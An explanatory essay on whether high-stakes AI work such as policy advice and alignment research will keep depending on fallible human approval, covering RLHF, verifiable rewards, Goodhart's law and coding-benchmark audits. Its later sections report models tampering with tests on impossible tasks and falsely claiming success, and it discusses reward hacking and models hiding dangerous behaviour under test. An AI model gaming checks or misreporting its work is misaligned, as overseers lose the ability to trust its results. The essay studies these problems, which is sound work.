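# Whether the highest-stakes future AI work will depend on unverifiable human judgment

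## The question and the argument behind it

Rater exploitation is an AI model's learned tendency to produce what its judges approve of instead of what is correct or useful. It can arise wherever developers train a model on human approval, because judges can approve of wrong answers. Since late 2024, developers have put much of their training effort into mathematics, programming and similar tasks, where a program scores the answers instead of a person. Some conclude that rater exploitation is disappearing. Others reply that the highest-stakes AI work (strategy and policy advice, decisions about what to research, AI safety research) has no known correct answers to check against, and that fallible people will continue to judge it.

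### How a model learns after pretraining

During pretraining, developers adjust a language model's internal parameters until it predicts the next word well across a vast body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant, so post-training follows. Developers usually train the model to imitate good sample answers first, then use reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. The two methods in dispute differ in where the score comes from.

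In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and two candidate summaries, then chose the better summary. The researchers used many such choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a post and a summary and returns a numerical score. They trained it so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts which one a labeller will choose. If summary A scores d points above summary B, the reward model puts the probability that a labeller prefers A at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.

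The last step trains the policy, which is the usual name for the model that writes the answers. It produces fresh summaries, and the algorithm raises the probability of those with a high reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary and r the reward model's score. The fraction compares the probability the policy now assigns to the summary with the probability the model assigned to it before this stage began. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy from writing summaries unlike any in the reward model's training data.

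The judge can also be an AI model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company's account of its reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. Either way, the result is an approval signal, which records whether a judge liked an output rather than whether the output was right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. The function can be simple. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model must put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a rule can compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler and a set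 of test cases check the code. Answer keys and test suites like these are checkers, meaning anything that judges an answer automatically.

DeepSeek's algorithm then samples sixteen answers to each question and weights each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully, after which the whole industry adopted it.

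### A summary and a sum

An article might report that a cold remedy shortened colds by a day in adults but did nothing for children. One summary states that the remedy shortens colds by a day, and a clumsier one adds that this held only for adults. A labeller who has skimmed the article may well prefer the first. Nothing in the procedure corrects this mistake, so the reward model learns from it as it would from any other choice. If enough labellers skim, the policy learns to write smooth summaries that leave out the qualifications.

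Lambert's example of a sum is adding up all the prime numbers below 20, which gives 77. A rule extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with 77. Because the rule ignores the derivation, a confident, well-organised response that ends in 75 earns nothing, and any response that ends in 77 earns full marks, even if its argument is ugly or faulty.

### What optimisation does to a proxy

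A labeller's occasional lapses matter mainly because training can select for outputs that benefit from them. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes outputs towards a high score on some signal. Picking the best of ten thousand summaries, or training for thousands of steps, applies far more of it than picking the better of two. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, an observation now called Goodhart's law.

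*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, repeats a list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which have counterparts in RLHF. The simplest is the regressional mechanism, in which score and quality correlate imperfectly, so the top-scoring summaries owe their scores partly to luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to illustrate the causal mechanism. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the correlation no longer holds. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. In the adversarial mechanism, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao,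 Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their own work were too weak to do this but considered it entirely plausible for later ones.

Lambert explains that a model that over-optimises gets better at the proxy, even on new examples, while the proxy becomes a worse measure of what its developers wanted. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve over-optimisation, because the reward is itself a learned model.

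In rater exploitation, the flaw lies in the human judge. A better reward model would stop giving high scores to rare words, but it would not help when labellers skim the article and prefer a misleading summary, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce that preference. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone, as long as its score rises when people are mistaken.

### The optimistic claim

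If the judge is the source of the flaw, training without one should avoid it, and developers of reasoning models have said something similar about their own practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". DeepSeek's researchers later declined to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, saying that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), likewise distinguishes preference tuning, which trains a model against a learned judge, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains it against a program.

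The argument also depends on scale. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) contrasts the short RLHF stage with training against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", which developers can continue for far longer, and attributes most of that year's progress in capability to this longer training. On this argument, developers devote their computing power to checkers because approval, unlike a checker, is a poor target under heavy optimisation, and approval therefore shapes a smaller share of a model's behaviour. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes a "verifier's law", by which AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If that is right, and if skill acquired on such tasks carries over to others as proponents hope, rater exploitation would fade without anyone having to repair human judgment.

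A narrow version of this is close to true by construction, since a model can't learn to please a rater who takes no part, but it can still learn to exploit the checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that rule-based rewards substantially reduce reward hacking, but lists format tricks, edge cases and memorised tests as remaining problems. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert reports models that exploit graders and test harnesses, which is hard to reconcile with his textbook's remark that models are "robust to over-optimization" in these domains. But a faulty test suite is a different problem from a fallible judge, and an engineer who finds the fault can usually fix it.

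The wide version of the argument, that the whole problem is going away, goes further than current practice supports. Lambert writes that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". DeepSeek kept preference rewards for general requests but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because using them for more steps risked reward hacking. Karpathy writes in his essay *Verifiability* that creative and strategic tasks are among those that lag, and that they can improve only through generalisation or imitation.

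### The opposing argument in five premises

The worry on the other side is about as old as the method. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that made-up facts in a summary do little harm and are easy to spot, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops this worry for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The argument below extends it to strategy, policy advice and the direction of research.

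1. Automatic checks cover only part of what people want from AI work.
2. Neither transfer from checkable tasks nor substitute rewards close the gap.
3. People will therefore go on judging strategy and policy advice, research direction and alignment research by approval.
4. Errors in this work cost the most.
5. Under optimisation pressure, models learn to exploit approval.

If all five premises hold, verifiable rewards can work perfectly on tasks with checkable results and still not stop models from exploiting human raters where that does the most damage.

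The argument depends on premise 1. If a checker could capture everything that people want from a piece of work, approval would have no role left and the critics would have to concede. Optimists can accept the premise without abandoning their position. They can no longer infer "the reward measures what we wanted" from "the reward is objective", but they can still argue that checkers will come to capture more of what people want, or that the rest will turn out well without being checked.

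Premise 2 rules out the second of these. Transfer means that training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it never trained on. Substitute rewards include rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer, and outcome feedback, such as whether a forecast came true. If either works well enough, the critics would have to concede that a model can become a good strategist without being shaped by anyone's approval. They could still reply, as Bowkis and colleagues do about transfer, that nobody can directly measure how well a skill has carried over to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. That is a weaker position, because it accepts that the advice may be good and claims only that we couldn't tell. If both routes failed, the optimists would be in a worse position, because they could no longer explain how success in mathematics is supposed to spread.

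Premise 3 depends on the first two premises and on a further factual claim, that neither checks nor substitutes are available in the areas it names. It can therefore fail for some areas and hold for others. If most alignment research turned out to consist of experiments with measurable results, the critics would lose that example but keep the rest. If the premise held, the optimists would have to give up the idea that changing the training settles the matter, because human approval also affects which outputs and models get selected. A minister who acts on whichever memo she finds most convincing creates some pressure towards convincing memos. So does a laboratory that keeps the model whose research proposals its staff like best, even if no human ratings were used in training.

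The fourth premise is about stakes, and none of the others supports it. Software that runs a power grid can largely be checked, yet a bug in it might do more harm than a bad policy paper. Without this premise, critics would still have a real problem, but they could no longer say it concerned the highest-stakes work. Bowkis and colleagues defend their version of the premise by pointing to error correction. Most fields find their mistakes by trying things out, whereas an over-optimistic verdict on the safety of an AI system could lead to the system being deployed before anyone notices the mistake. If that is right, the optimists can't be reassured by how much work is checkable, since a small share of the work may carry most of the risk.

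Without premise 5, the argument shows only that people will go on relying on fallible judgment, as they always have. Goodhart's law alone doesn't settle the point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large discrepancies are not so rare, favour the strong form.

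It also matters what kind of errors judges make. Random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, so training has little consistent error to reinforce. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and they expect training on feedback to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Without this effect, critics could still object that humans are fallible, but would have no reason to think that training makes the problem worse. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, optimists can no longer assume that a short RLHF stage is harmless. They would have to show, for each kind of work, that the pressure to win approval stays low enough or that the judges are good enough to withstand it.

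## What makes a task checkable

The critics' first premise is that automatic checks cover only part of what people want from AI work. Judging it requires some account of what lets a program check a task at all. Jason Wei's verifier's law offers one: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

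1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Speed and scalability matter because reinforcement learning needs a great many verdicts. Suppose one training step covers 100 questions, with 16 answers to each. A program that takes a second per answer can check all 1,600 in under half an hour on a single processor, and in seconds on many. An expert who takes three hours per answer would need 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and training takes thousands of steps. Continuous reward is less essential. Most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, but averaging those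 marks over many problems gives a graded score.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can quickly confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping, and it can rank any two arrangements by the size of the outer hexagon. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

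As evidence for the law, he notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But people who build benchmarks choose tasks they can grade, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare against. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a series of forum posts on measuring AI capability, argues that this selection makes AI systems look more capable than they are, but it offers only anecdotal evidence that models do worse on hand-graded tasks.

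Wei's list also does not account for Goodhart's law. A test suite might agree with expert reviewers on 99% of ordinary programs and still be a poor training target if a model can learn to write the kind on which they disagree. For this reason, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding models, rates training signals on robustness under optimisation as well as on scalability and faithfulness.

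### Easy, equal and reversed gaps

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how hard a task is to do and how hard a finished answer is to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes a case where the gap is enormous. Recovering two primes of a thousand digits each from their product alone is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can check them in a split second by multiplying. Sudoku is a more familiar example.

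Other tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's most lopsided example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in a moment but would need years to test.

Preparation can make a task easier to check without changing the task itself. With an answer key, checking the 900-digit sum is trivial. With a good set of tests, nobody has to read a program line by line to see whether it works. Wei calls this front-loading, because someone does the hard part of the checking once, in advance, and every later check is easy. The preparation doesn't always cover every answer. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up an obscure name.

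Checkability also depends on who attempts the task. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, twelve models released over three years attempted the same research-reproduction task. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks that now seem impossible to check may seem so for the same reason.

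### Specifying and verifying

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that neural networks automate what people can verify, whereas conventional software automates what people can specify. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write out its procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Neural networks don't need a written procedure, because developers instead choose an objective, such as the share of images classified correctly, and training searches for a network that scores well on it.

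Karpathy asks whether an AI system can practise the task. The environment must be resettable, so the system can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can reward those attempts. Wei's list doesn't include the first condition, which rules out a good deal of policy work. A government can't ban the export of a technology, watch the results for five years, then return to the starting point and try a licence scheme instead.

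Karpathy includes the amount of time people spend watching videos among his examples of verifiable tasks. A platform can measure viewing time precisely, but the measurement doesn't show whether that time was well spent. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a 2019 talk, addresses this difference by pairing closed tasks with open-ended ones. It pairs winning at Go with designing a great board game, and persuading Bob to buy a book with finding a book that will help him. Part of each open-ended task is working out what success means. Replacing an open-ended task with its closed partner produces something a program can score, but the score doesn't measure success at the original task.

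### The comparison with NP

Computer science has a precise version of the generation–verification gap. A problem belongs to the class NP if there is a fast checking program V such that

the answer for input x is "yes" exactly when some short certificate w makes V(x, w) = 1.

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, and "short" limits the length of w in the same way. For sudoku on grids of any size, x is the unfinished grid and w is a completed one. V checks that w keeps the given numbers and repeats no number in any row, column or box. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve fast, not just check fast. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems can be checked fast but not solved fast.

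John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking is not always easier than doing. He argues that the P ≠ NP conjecture compares the two only where checking is already easy, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. As a counterexample, he notes that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no checker can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

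Several commenters replied that this leaves out the certificate. How hard work is to check depends partly on what the checker may demand from whoever did it. To convince a client that a program will stop, a programmer can write it without loops, and the client can reject anything less clear. In Cook's primes example, nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but the person who made the number can hand over the primes.

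This remedy is hard to apply to some claims. One commenter's example is the claim that a plan contains no hidden message. A single decoded message would refute it, but there may be no short way to show that every possible method of decoding the plan would find nothing. The claim "This code has no security holes" has the same form.

*Programming Puzzles*, by Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, provides the cleanest examples of problems with a fixed test. Each puzzle is a short program, and the solver must find an input that makes it return "true". The program completely defines success, so no answer key is necessary.

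The comparison with NP fails for someone buying a refrigerator who asks "which option is best for me?", because she has no program that can check an answer. Her stated preferences and past purchases don't reliably predict what she will value over the years. If she could write a function that scored any refrigerator by her long-term values, she could score every model in the shop and choose the highest. But she lacks a definition of success, and more computing power won't supply one. A purported proof that one model is best wouldn't help either, because she couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about her values.

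### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks people can usually check work that they couldn't have done. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, claims that checking is much easier than doing in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and a buyer can test a graphics chip without knowing how to build it. If Christiano is right, people could delegate even alignment research to AI systems and keep the good results.

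In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that delegation usually disappoints clients who lack expertise. When outsourcing succeeds, he says, it is usually because the client could have done the work, or because the product is standardised and experts monitor one another. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, commissioned an app to track customers and got a mess. A commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that nobody needs to know how to program to notice that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but answered that his uncle would have needed to know how to program to pick a competent developer.

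A commenter called DirectedEvolution made the strongest case against Wentworth in that discussion. The Apollo 11 mission was extremely hard to engineer, yet anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. A president who knew nothing about rockets could have offered a prize for it. The commenter contrasted the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which a conventional trial showed to work, with the smallpox vaccine that Louis XV had ample money to offer a prize for, when medicine had no standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. Wentworth largely accepted this account, and both agreed that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify a solution to alignment.

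Wentworth's best examples are flaws that buyers don't know to look for. A desk and screen may hold the neck at a bad angle, and by the time it aches the cause is no longer obvious. He thinks most household goods have defects like this, because manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Defenders of Christiano's view reply that spotting a bad chair is still easier than building a good one. That is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute over delegation, because checking could be a hundred times easier than doing and still be too hard for the person who has to do it. Wentworth's argument requires only one property that is both essential and hard to verify, and an AI system's safety might depend on such a property.

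Christiano's best reply is that detecting whether a program has a security hole is very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is easy, because the person reporting it can demonstrate the attack. If AI systems look for flaws, people need only judge specific claims about them. Wentworth answered that nobody would notice the cases in which this fails, and that juries' unreliability suggests ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer has found the real flaw in an argument. Christiano replied that one can check cases where the truth eventually comes out. He had examined entries to a contest for innocent-looking but malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

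That is good evidence about reported flaws, but not about whether any remain unreported. Optimisation can also make work harder to check without intent to deceive. In 2024, OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* reported that human evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Christiano's claim looks strongest where someone can run the work or demonstrate a flaw in it. He extends the claim to philosophy and alignment ideas, which are closer to the work the critics worry about, but concedes that the evidence there is less objective.

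### Six ways to be hard to check

This dispute is difficult partly because "hard to verify" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A task is **expensive** to check when people know how to check it but each check takes a lot of skilled labour or equipment, as with fact-checking a long essay. Spending more money and doing more of the work in advance both help, so expensive tasks are the most likely to become suitable for automatic training.

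A check is **slow** when the relevant evidence takes time to arrive. For example, measuring the effects of ten years of dieting takes at least ten years, however many doctors work on it.

**Noisy** results depend partly on luck. Suppose a trader wins 52% of her bets at even odds. A single win is almost no evidence of her skill. After n independent bets, the standard error of her observed success rate is about 0.5/√n, so she needs about 2,500 bets before her two-point edge over a coin flip is as large as two standard errors.

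On a **subjective** task, the right answer depends on whose preferences count. Two patients with the same medical facts may reasonably make different choices about laser surgery because one minds the risk of complications more.

A task is **conceptually confused** when nobody can say clearly what would count as success, even by their own standards. Ought's example of increasing the value a company creates for society is close to this. People who disagree about it may each be unsure what the phrase means, as well as having different preferences.

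Finally, a check is **dangerous** when the most informative test might cause the very harm that people want to avoid.

### Fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues make another distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about whether a mathematical result has been proved. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. *Benchmarking Real Work* also calls a task fuzzy if its goal is clear but hard to check. By that definition, the bison diet is fuzzy because it takes years to test, even if everyone agrees on what good health is.

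A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Nobody can write a precise rule for which arrangements of pixels show a bus, but people recognise buses easily, so a program can score a model's guesses against human labels. The training still depends on human judgment, but this causes few problems because that judgment is nearly always right.

Hard-to-supervise tasks are marked by systematic error, which, unlike ordinary disagreement, can't be corrected by adding judges. Suppose 101 judges independently compare two answers and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if something about the worse answer gives each judge a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges makes that mistake more likely.

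Agreement among experts therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. In 1880, a question about the aether might well have seemed to meet Wei's first condition, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is.

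### Eight tasks compared

The table applies these distinctions to eight tasks that people might give to an AI system.

| Task | Main obstacles to checking | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Expensive | Writing it in a language that a proof checker can read |
| Bug fix | Expensive | Tests that cover most of what the program does |
| Novel diet | Slow, expensive, noisy | A long trial with many participants |
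| Essay | Expensive, subjective | Fact-checking, and agreement on what the essay is for |
| Trade | Noisy | Thousands of similar trades |
| Export-control policy | Slow, noisy, subjective | Agreed aims and a comparable country without the policy |
| Research agenda | Slow, conceptually confused | A tested account of what makes a question worth pursuing |
| Safety verdict on an AI system | Dangerous, conceptually confused | Safe measurements that reliably predict behaviour in use |

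The proof and the bug fix have clear standards of correctness. When either is called "unverifiable", it is usually because nobody has yet done the work of checking it. That can matter, since Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. But once the flaw was found, nobody disputed that it was one.

People know what they want from the diet and the trade, and how to measure it. The diet is unverifiable in the sense that its result isn't known yet. The trade's result may arrive within a day, exact to the penny, but one result isn't enough to tell whether the trade was a good bet or a lucky one. A developer could train on thousands of trades so that the luck averages out, but couldn't do the same with diets that each take ten years to test.

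An essay can be hard to check in two ways. Its factual claims may take days to check, but the checking can be finished. Two good editors can know all the facts and still disagree about whether the essay is worth reading, so calling that judgment "unverifiable" means that there may be no single verdict to find.

Suppose a government restricts sales of advanced chips to another country, and that country's chip industry falls behind over the next five years. Nobody can verify whether the policy was a success, for two reasons. The industry might have fallen behind anyway, and nobody can rerun those years without the restriction to find out. People who agree about the policy's effects may also disagree about how much lost trade the added security was worth.

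A research agenda is also hard to check because the directions a laboratory turns down produce no results to compare with those it pursues. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. They point out that whole fields have put great effort into unproductive hypotheses, so even experienced researchers' approval is weak evidence that an agenda is good.

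Whether an AI system is safe may have a definite answer. The system either would or wouldn't do serious harm if people relied on it, even if nobody knows how to turn the available test results into a sound estimate. Good behaviour under test doesn't settle the question. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* warns that a system that behaves well may be safe or may just be good at hiding dangerous actions. The direct test would be to give the system a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues, citing Griffin, argue that alignment can't safely rely on this kind of trial and error.

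## What a passed test leaves unchecked

Software should be the optimists' strongest case. A bug fix has a clear standard of correctness, developers already write tests for their own purposes, and a computer can run those tests thousands of times a day. If automatic checks miss much of what people want even in software, the critics' first premise probably also holds in fields where work is harder to test.

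A test suite is a collection of small programs. Each one runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes a function that cuts text at given positions. The function has to treat an emoji as one character even if the computer stores it as several. Human developers had written 26 tests for it. The possible texts are endless, so the tests cover only a sample, and a function that passes all 26 could still fail on a writing system that nobody thought to include.

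The tests also check only what the function returns. They can't show whether a colleague could read the code or safely change it in two years, or whether it has a security hole that nobody has thought to test for. Intent is even harder to test, because a test covers only what its author thought to specify, and a program can pass every test without doing the job its user wanted.

### What maintainers would accept

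To find out how much these omissions matter in practice, METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up as an agent that could run commands and edit files. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent, which couldn't see the tests, passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work.

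Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, too few to show much about how often passing code is unusable, but their faults help explain why it can be. One didn't correctly do what the task asked, even though it passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other faults such as brittle or unreadable code. METR roughly estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a project maintainer had needed for the average task.

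In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real bug reports with tests, and came from five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

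That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR had mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, test scores were 35 points higher than the maintainers' scores before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

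Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the bug. The tests don't measure code quality, but a better test suite would have caught the other two problems.

The choice of judge also changes how capable a model looks. METR often summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Judged by the maintainers, their horizons were 8 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates are shaky, because most SWE-bench problems are short and METR had to extrapolate. But they suggest that models with similar test scores can differ a good deal in how usable their code is, and METR found GPT-5's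 code quality substantially weaker.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it's hard to separate the project's standards from the reviewer's. Newer models may do better, since most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

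An optimist could object that METR measured a checker against maintainers' approval, and approval is the signal that critics distrust. The objection has some force on matters of taste, since the maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. It has much less force when a maintainer says a patch leaves the bug in place, because anyone can confirm that by running the program.

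### Auditing the tests

OpenAI has checked the tests themselves and found many of them faulty. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

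The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagramming tool display type information. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three, and models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

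Those 138 problems alone put the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark above 16%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier said it was confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. When OpenAI created the benchmark, it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to try to remove flawed ones.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but OpenAI's audit suggests that some of those patches were good. If so, the 24-point gap is somewhat too large. However, METR's spot check found that the tests had wrongly failed a patch on only one of 27 problems, and the finding that maintainers would reject half of the patches that passed doesn't depend on the assumption.

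A model can pass a test that requires an unstated name if the answer was in its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors had thought nearly impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. A high score therefore depended partly on what a model had seen in training.

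OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over the preceding eight months.

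Most of these flaws make models look worse than they are, but they could also encourage exploitation in training. An overly strict test would reward a model for guessing what its author had in mind and penalise correct work that took another route. SWE-bench Pro also had tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. A model trained on such tests could learn to implement only the part they cover.

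### Tasks with no honest solution

Low-coverage tests can reward a model for careless work. Developers also look for deliberate cheating, and one way is to set an impossible task, such as writing a function whose tests require two different answers to the same input. The model can report that the task is impossible, or it can cheat by tampering with the tests or writing code that detects which test is running and returns the answer needed to pass.

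Bowkis and colleagues cite two results of this kind from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different behaviors. Anthropic counted attempts to defeat a checker. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, counted false reports of success, and its findings appear in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. A model could do one of these without the other, for example by tampering with a test and openly saying so.

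The false reports are closer to rater exploitation because they are aimed at the person reading them. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 made false reports more often than GPT-5.4 (7%) or GPT-5.3 Codex (10%), but found no deception in its other tests of whether GPT-5.5 would hide important information.

The kind of cheating Anthropic measured responds to instructions, though unevenly. On coding problems, a prompt telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat cut its rate from 45% to 12.5%. The same kind of prompt cut the rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, only from 45% to 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24%). Without the prompt, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, cheated less on both kinds of task, at 37.5% on the coding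 problems and 13.3% on the computer tasks. Even these measurements need checking, since Anthropic (2025) had to correct the impossible-task figures it had published for Claude Opus 4.

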